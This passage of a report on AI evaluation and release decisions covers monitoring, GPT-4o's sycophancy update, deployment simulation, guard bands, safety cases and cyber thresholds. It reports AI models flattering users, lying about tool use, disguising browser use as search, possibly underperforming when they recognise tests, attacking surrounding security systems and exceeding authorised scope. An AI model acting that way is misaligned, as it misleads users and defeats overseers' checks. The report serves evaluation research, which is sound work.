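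The team also reviewed 87 research papers, starting with 23 and adding others from their references and from attendees' suggestions. Staff drafted a set of monitoring categories, with some help from three language models that sorted the papers' abstracts, and attendees at the largest workshop criticised the draft. Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' statements into the revised categories, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

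There are six categories. The middle column below applies them to the shop's assistant, and the last one lists obstacles from the report.

| Category | What the shop could monitor | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether refund advice stays correct | Few reliable answers to check against; gradual decline is hard to detect; no agreed baseline |
| Operations | Whether replies still arrive within three seconds | Records scattered across many computers; hidden labour costs |
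| Human factors | Whether customers understand the advice and act on it sensibly | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want; people ignore requests for feedback |
| Security | Whether anyone tricks it into revealing customer data | Models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether it follows consumer law and the developer's terms of service | Many organizations don't track breaches of terms; rules vary and keep changing |
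| Large-scale impacts | Whether customers are better off overall | No agreed measures of benefit; incident reports miss widespread small harms; nobody can follow open-weight copies |

Small harms spread across many people are easy to miss. If the assistant talked 10,000 customers out of valid $10 claims, they would lose $100,000 in total, but perhaps none of them would notice or complain. The shop would have to look for the loss in its accounts, because no single conversation would look like an incident.

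Other obstacles affect every category. Attendees wanted standards for what to monitor and how, and some didn't know what they were supposed to do after finding an anomaly. Monitoring costs money, and qualified staff are hard to hire. Companies also have little incentive to publish what they find, since reporting incidents can make them look worse than competitors that don't.

The report lists what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. The number of comments in a category partly depends on who came to the workshops. For example, human factors made up a larger share of the attendees' comments than of the research excerpts. Rao and colleagues suggest that this could mean researchers have neglected the subject. That seems plausible, but confirming it would require a broader survey. The workshops also took place more than a year before AI agents broke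 into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, so practitioners might now emphasize security more.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company missed the problem.

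The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's stored sets of test questions, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect a model that flattered ordinary users. OpenAI researchers were working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

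The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although their notes didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users, and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

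The A/B test is the most instructive of the failures. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings in its A/B tests to judge whether users were better off. Flattery can raise those ratings without helping anyone. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but not whether they were better off. In its first explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

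OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. The promise about impressions will be hard to apply consistently. Testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a good model, and a developer can't judge how much weight to give their impressions unless it records how often they turn out to be right.

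### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

OpenAI had no test for the property that mattered. A developer can also test roughly the right property but define it in a way that doesn't suit the people who use the product. This happened with an Epic Systems model that uses hospital patients' electronic records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model, which was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals, against the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays, or about 7%.

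Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of only 0.63 (guessing gives 0.5). Epic's documents and other data from the company had put it between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, finding about 840 and missing about 1,700. It also raised false alarms in about 6,100 stays, so only 12% of its alerts were correct. Of the stays without an alert, 95% were free of sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% of all stays that were.

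Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the hospital's comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins. A billing code records what the hospital charged for and gives little information about when the patient became ill, which matters because a warning is useful only if it comes early.

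The Michigan figures don't necessarily apply to other hospitals either. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of several hospitals, which found that the model did worse in those with more sepsis, more patients with multiple conditions and more cancer patients. Each hospital would therefore have to check the model on its own patients.

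### Code that passes and code that people accept

Tests of AI-written software have a similar weakness. A fix in SWE-bench Verified only has to pass automatic tests, but a project's maintainers want more than that before they add the code.

To measure the difference, METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written contributions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. The acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. With that average gap, an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark would write code that maintainers accept about 36% of the time.

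Maintainers are inconsistent and might reject some good code written by people, so METR also had them review human-written fixes and adjusted the results. For example, if maintainers accepted only 80% of the human fixes, an AI acceptance rate of 32% would count as 40%. METR's finding of roughly half already includes this adjustment.

Some rejected code was badly written or broke other parts of the project. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the contributions failed to fix the underlying problem, so style was not the only reason for rejection.

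The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, so the gap may differ for current ones. The study gave agents only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. Because the maintainers were taking part in a study, their decisions aren't records of real use, though they are closer to it than automatic test results are.

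The faulty tests OpenAI found in its audits of coding benchmarks reject correct solutions, so they make scores too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change. Removing only these overly strict tests would raise the score and could make it a worse predictor of what maintainers accept.

### Replaying real conversations before release

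A developer could predict behaviour in use more directly by testing a new model on real conversations with an old one. OpenAI does this in what it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and remove information that identifies the users.
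2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count them in the same way in real conversations and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues tried this on models from the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about the use of tools. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for six of them in GPT-5.4, including the one with the least accurate forecast of the 20.

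| Misbehaviour | Old model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

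The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though that rate tripled. It was wrong about calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was far below the old rate, but the real rate tripled. The simulation also predicted slightly less emotional reliance than before, but the rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level. OpenAI had been studying emotional reliance, outside its launch process, at the time of the GPT-4o episode.

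OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the studied releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecast can achieve a high correlation largely by ranking them correctly.

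Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One, Challenging Prompts, uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, the figures are 74% and 59%. OpenAI reasonably emphasizes the large changes because they matter most for safety, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

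The other method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation didn't beat this method overall. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. In the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, which is where predictions are most needed, the simulation was more accurate for 8.

The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. This protects the forecasts from hindsight, but only the first set could have informed a launch decision, and that set didn't significantly beat either of the simpler methods.

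Predictions will probably improve. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 in its own real conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates. Differences between the replay and the live service explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team has since fixed what it thinks was the main difference, but measuring how much that helps would require another release.

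The simulation does well on the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of records from traditional tests. An automated search of the replies would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is encouraging, but it is one example of a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

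Agents are harder to replay because they change files and contact other computers. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools, as in the replays of the Mythos 5 attacks, and used about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. A separate model then tried to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated record. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

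OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The chat study left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for any of them.

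### What outsiders can do with public conversations

The simulation needs recent private conversations, which only the developer has. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share.

In Williams and colleagues' study, forecasts from WildChat, a public dataset, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore use public data to estimate roughly how often an ordinary chatbot misbehaves.

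Sheahan and Carroll found average errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the other kinds. WildChat mostly contains short chats, so it contains little evidence about long tasks with tools. Outsiders are therefore least able to forecast misbehaviour in the kind of use whose risks are growing fastest. Sheahan and Carroll, who work on the private data themselves, call for newer public collections that include agents' work.

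### What monitoring cannot show

Monitoring often detects harm only after it has happened. OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update four days after the rollout started, which is quick for a product used by hundreds of millions of people but was too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement. If a model gave someone a working recipe for a nerve agent, that person could copy it in much less than four days.

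The developer of an open-weight model can observe use on its own servers, but it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers, so it may never find out about problems that arise there. A participant in one of NIST's workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

It is also hard to tell what would have happened without the model. Suppose that reports of email scams rise by 20% in the year after a release. The model may have helped the scammers, but they may also have used a competitor's model, or victims may have become more willing to report scams. An A/B test can measure a model's effects on its own users, but it is much less useful for scams, because the victims aren't in the experiment and a scammer who gets the old version can borrow an account with the new one.

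A lack of reported failures is also weak evidence, because the monitors may miss failures or nobody may yet have used the model in the way that causes them. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a similar warning about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Turning failures into new tests

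Developers can use what they find after release to improve the next round of tests. When the shop discovers that customers ask about warranties, it can write warranty questions with correct answers and test the next version of the assistant on them. OpenAI similarly added sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it now tracks calculator hacking in every simulation.

Rerunning prompts that were collected because an old model failed on them works well for checking whether a known fault has come back. It is less reliable for judging whether a new model is better overall, because some of those failures may have been chance. Suppose a model fails at random on 1% of prompts. If its developer collected 1,000 failures and reran those prompts, the same model would fail on only about ten. A new model that is no better would also fail on about ten, and would appear to have fixed 99% of the problems.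 Real failures are less random, so the effect is smaller, but it may be one reason Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of change so poorly.

The remedy is to rerun the old model on the same prompts as the new one, and to test both on a random sample of conversations. The developer should also keep some of the collected failures out of training.

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts, and later the real rates, in system cards. This would take little extra work once the developer had made the measurements. After several releases, outsiders could see how often the forecasts had been right without reading any private conversations, although they would still have to trust the developer's counts.

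## How test results become a release decision

Deciding whether to release a model takes more than an accurate forecast of its behaviour. Somebody also has to decide how much dangerous ability or misbehaviour is acceptable, and what to do when a result is too uncertain to show whether the model is within that limit. Metrologists handle this uncertainty with a decision rule. A 2012 guide from JCGM, the committee responsible for the GUM, defines this as a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item.

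### Keeping a margin below the limit

Suppose a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if its true score on a set of cyber tasks is below 50%. The model scores 44%, with an expanded uncertainty of 7.8 points, as in the earlier uncertainty budget. (These figures are invented too.)

The simplest rule is to accept any score below 50%. This rule, called simple acceptance, is widely used. But if a score falls just under the limit, the chance that the true value is above it is nearly 50%. Under a stricter rule, guarded acceptance, the developer leaves a margin called a guard band between the limit and the highest score that passes. A common choice is to make the guard band as wide as the expanded uncertainty:

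acceptance limit = 50 − 7.8 = 42.2%

| Measured score | Chance that the true score is above 50% | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 40% | Pass | Fail |
| 44% | 6% | Pass | Fail |
| 42.2% | 2.3% | Pass | Pass |
| 40% | 0.5% | Pass | Pass |

The model with 44% therefore fails under guarded acceptance. (The chances assume that the errors follow a bell curve and that the tester knew nothing about the model beforehand.)

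A guard band also rejects some models that are within the limit. A model with a true score of 44% would fail about two times in three. JCGM calls the chance of wrongly accepting an item the consumer's risk and the chance of wrongly rejecting one the producer's risk. A wider margin reduces the consumer's risk but increases the producer's. With a dangerous capability, the consumer's risk also falls on people who never use the model, which is a good reason for a wide margin. Better measurement can reduce both risks, but perhaps not by much. Using four times as many questions would raise the acceptance limit only to 43.9%, so a score of 44% would still fail.

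Some decision rules put the margin on the other side of the limit, so that a reading counts as a violation only if it is far enough past the limit. In one of JCGM's examples, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was going faster than the limit of 100 km/h before they issue a ticket. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they need a reading of about 107 km/h. A developer that applied this rule to dangerous capabilities would treat a model as harmless until the evidence that it was dangerous was overwhelming. Metrologists can calculate the risks of either rule, but JCGM describes the choice of limits as "business or policy decisions".

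JCGM's method assumes that the tester has already corrected for every significant bias she recognises. She may recognise weak elicitation as a bias, but she usually can't correct for it with any confidence. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests that better tools and prompts would add about 6 points, with a standard uncertainty of 4 points. This correction raises the score to 50%, exactly at the limit, and raises the combined standard uncertainty from 3.9 to 5.6 points. To pass, the original score would have to be below about 33%. Even that threshold may be too high, because a new model could benefit from better tools far more than earlier models did.

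### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Developers often define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, bars the release of a model with a High level of dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, the framework also requires sufficient safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs.

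Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the Critical level in cyber security in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The definition doesn't say how many systems count as "many", so nobody could calculate a guard band for it.

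On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the conclusion came from expert assessments and internal evaluations over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. This resembles guarded acceptance, in that OpenAI had no proof that Astra had reached the level but acted as if it had, because the tests couldn't rule it out.

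By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to name Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

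This evidence is fairly strong, because a single genuine success proves that the model has the ability. The maintainers of the affected software can also check whether the two new flaws are real. A browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems, but if OpenAI classified Astra too high, the main consequences were delay and extra restrictions.

The evidence for releasing Astra is harder to assess. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Repeated attempts aren't independent, but if they were, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. Filters and monitoring add further protection, but OpenAI's announcement didn't include a success rate for attacks against the model's refusals,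 filters and monitoring combined.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving very hard or impossible tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In UK AISI's pre-release simulations, however, Astra carried out unrequested attacks far more often than Sol. Both results could be correct, since the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have had far too simple a picture of which model was safer.

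In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. Its September announcement mentioned external red-teaming but didn't name an outside evaluator. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical classification. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment evaluations to Astra's system card, so some of the published evidence is newer than the release decision it supports.

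OpenAI also had more options than releasing Astra or withholding it. It had delayed parts of Astra's development, and it initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers while offering everyone else a more restricted version. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain results, but it means that a statement that a model "passed" its tests can refer to any of several products.

### One threshold reached, and one model held back

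Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological risk but not the next. The finding that it had not reached the next threshold is harder to support, because a model's failure in a test is weaker evidence than a success, and few developers would wait months for an uplift trial. Outside testers are therefore most useful when they try to overturn a finding that a model is below a threshold, because one success would be enough.

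The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had instead shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This evidence also came from OpenAI itself, but it is easier to believe than company tests that support a launch, because a company that holds back a model gives up revenue. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

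### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case sets out each step from the evidence to the conclusion, so critics can challenge the weakest step. If readers get only a list of test scores, they have to work out for themselves why the scores should reassure them.

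The simplest kind for an AI model is an argument from inability, which holds that the model can't do serious harm even if somebody wants it to. A developer might argue as follows that releasing a model won't make serious cyberattacks much more likely:

1. To contribute much to a serious attack, a model would need at least one of a few abilities, such as finding unknown flaws or taking over a company network. Threat analysis and interviews with security experts support this.
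2. The developer's tests would reveal those abilities. Evidence of construct validity supports this.
3. The model fails the tests by more than the guard band, even with good tools, large budgets and further training. Test results and elicitation records support this.
4. Nothing that users can add after release would change the result. Experience with earlier models supports this.

The argument depends on all four steps. If the steps were independent, a reader who was 90% confident in each would be only about 66% confident that all four hold. The model might still be harmless if a step failed, but the developer would not have shown that it is.

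The steps can also share a weakness. If the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, its poor scores would be misleading, and so would the developer's evidence that elicitation had worked. Adding evidence therefore doesn't always make a case much stronger.

A developer can't argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model passes the tests for it, or comes close enough that the developer can't rule the ability out. Leading models have already reached this point for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's simulated company, and OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will stop people from using the ability, and that the model won't use it unprompted. Evidence for these claims has to come from red-teaming, behavioural tests and monitoring, and it is usually harder to interpret than a model's failure on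 an easy task. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on safeguards that users can remove.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the developer usually writes them. A team that wants to launch will look for evidence that the model is safe and may not look very hard for a missing step. An independent reviewer with enough access and time to attack the argument would help, especially if the developer had to publish the objections along with its answers.

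### A secret threshold for cyber ability

The US government has its own threshold for cyber ability, and it is classified. President Trump created the process in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives in full. It has three main steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
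3. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

An earlier draft had a period of 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The threshold determines which models the government wants to see early, not which models a company may release. The order sets no penalty for a worrying result and doesn't authorise any mandatory licence. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Because the benchmark covers only cyber ability, a model that gave dangerous help with biology could fall outside the process.

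*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House kept the finished framework secret and would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake in the standard or the decision. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

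The government has reasonable grounds for keeping some details of its testing secret, but not all of them. Published test tasks could end up in training data, and a developer who knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. A detailed list of tasks might also show foreign attackers which weaknesses American agencies worry about most. But the government could explain how it allows for uncertainty and weak elicitation, and report how many models it has tested, without revealing any tasks.

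The research centres would let specialists check the classified parts in private. They would be independent of AI developers but less clearly so of the government, since they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their review would still be an improvement, because audits of respected benchmarks have found many errors that the makers missed.

### The White House accord

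On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models in areas such as cyber security and biological threats, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an external auditor, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

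The companies agreed on dates with administration officials on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for implementing their controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by the same date. An auditor hired on schedule could start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could use that time to help find gaps in a draft, but an auditor who helps write the standards will be less independent when judging whether the company meets them.

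Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with the American system for cars, in which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. The accord has no equivalent for any of the three. The administration might propose more after its new Super Intelligence Force delivers its report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due around the beginning of February 2027.

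### Audits and testing in law

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, so a developer there can't promise an audit and then skip it when the results might be embarrassing. But the value of an audit depends on what the auditor examines. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own written procedures, the company could pass while using a benchmark with a faulty answer key or a threshold too vague for any model to exceed. To judge a release decision, the auditor would also have to examine whether the tests support the developer's claims.

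The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce any "systemic" risks. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

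Unlike the American order, the Act can therefore attach consequences to a test result. But it doesn't require the Commission's approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so the developer first decides whether to release the model, and the Commission may intervene later. Recall would work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

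### What an accredited laboratory has shown

If outside testers are to have this much influence, it would help to know which are competent. In most other fields, laboratories can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, examines a laboratory's staff, equipment, records, impartiality and procedures, then accredits it for a list of specific tests. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water is not accredited to test it for bacteria unless that test is also on the list.

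The standard also covers pass and fail results. Its definition of a decision rule, quoted in MHForce's (2026) guide for calibration laboratories, is almost the same as JCGM's. A laboratory that declares a product within a limit has to document the rule it used. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) has an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty, and works through examples with guard bands and maximum acceptable risks of a wrong pass. A similar requirement would improve most AI test reports, which often compare a score with a threshold and leave out the uncertainty.

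Accrediting AI testing laboratories could also reduce some practical failures, such as broken virtual machines, missing records of prompts, and set-up errors that give a model too much access. Accreditation would be harder to keep up to date than in most fields, because testers revise their tasks and tools every few months. Laboratories would need to be free to change their accredited methods without a new assessment each time.

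But accreditation doesn't certify that a test is valid for every claim people make from its result. The standard does require a laboratory to check that a method it has developed suits its intended use, but that use may be much narrower than the customer's conclusion. An accredited laboratory could have tested Epic's sepsis model against hospital billing codes, reported the AUC with a proper interval and made no mistakes. It would have soundly measured how well the model predicted billing codes, but doctors would still have needed a separate study to find out whether the model's alarms came early enough to help their patients.
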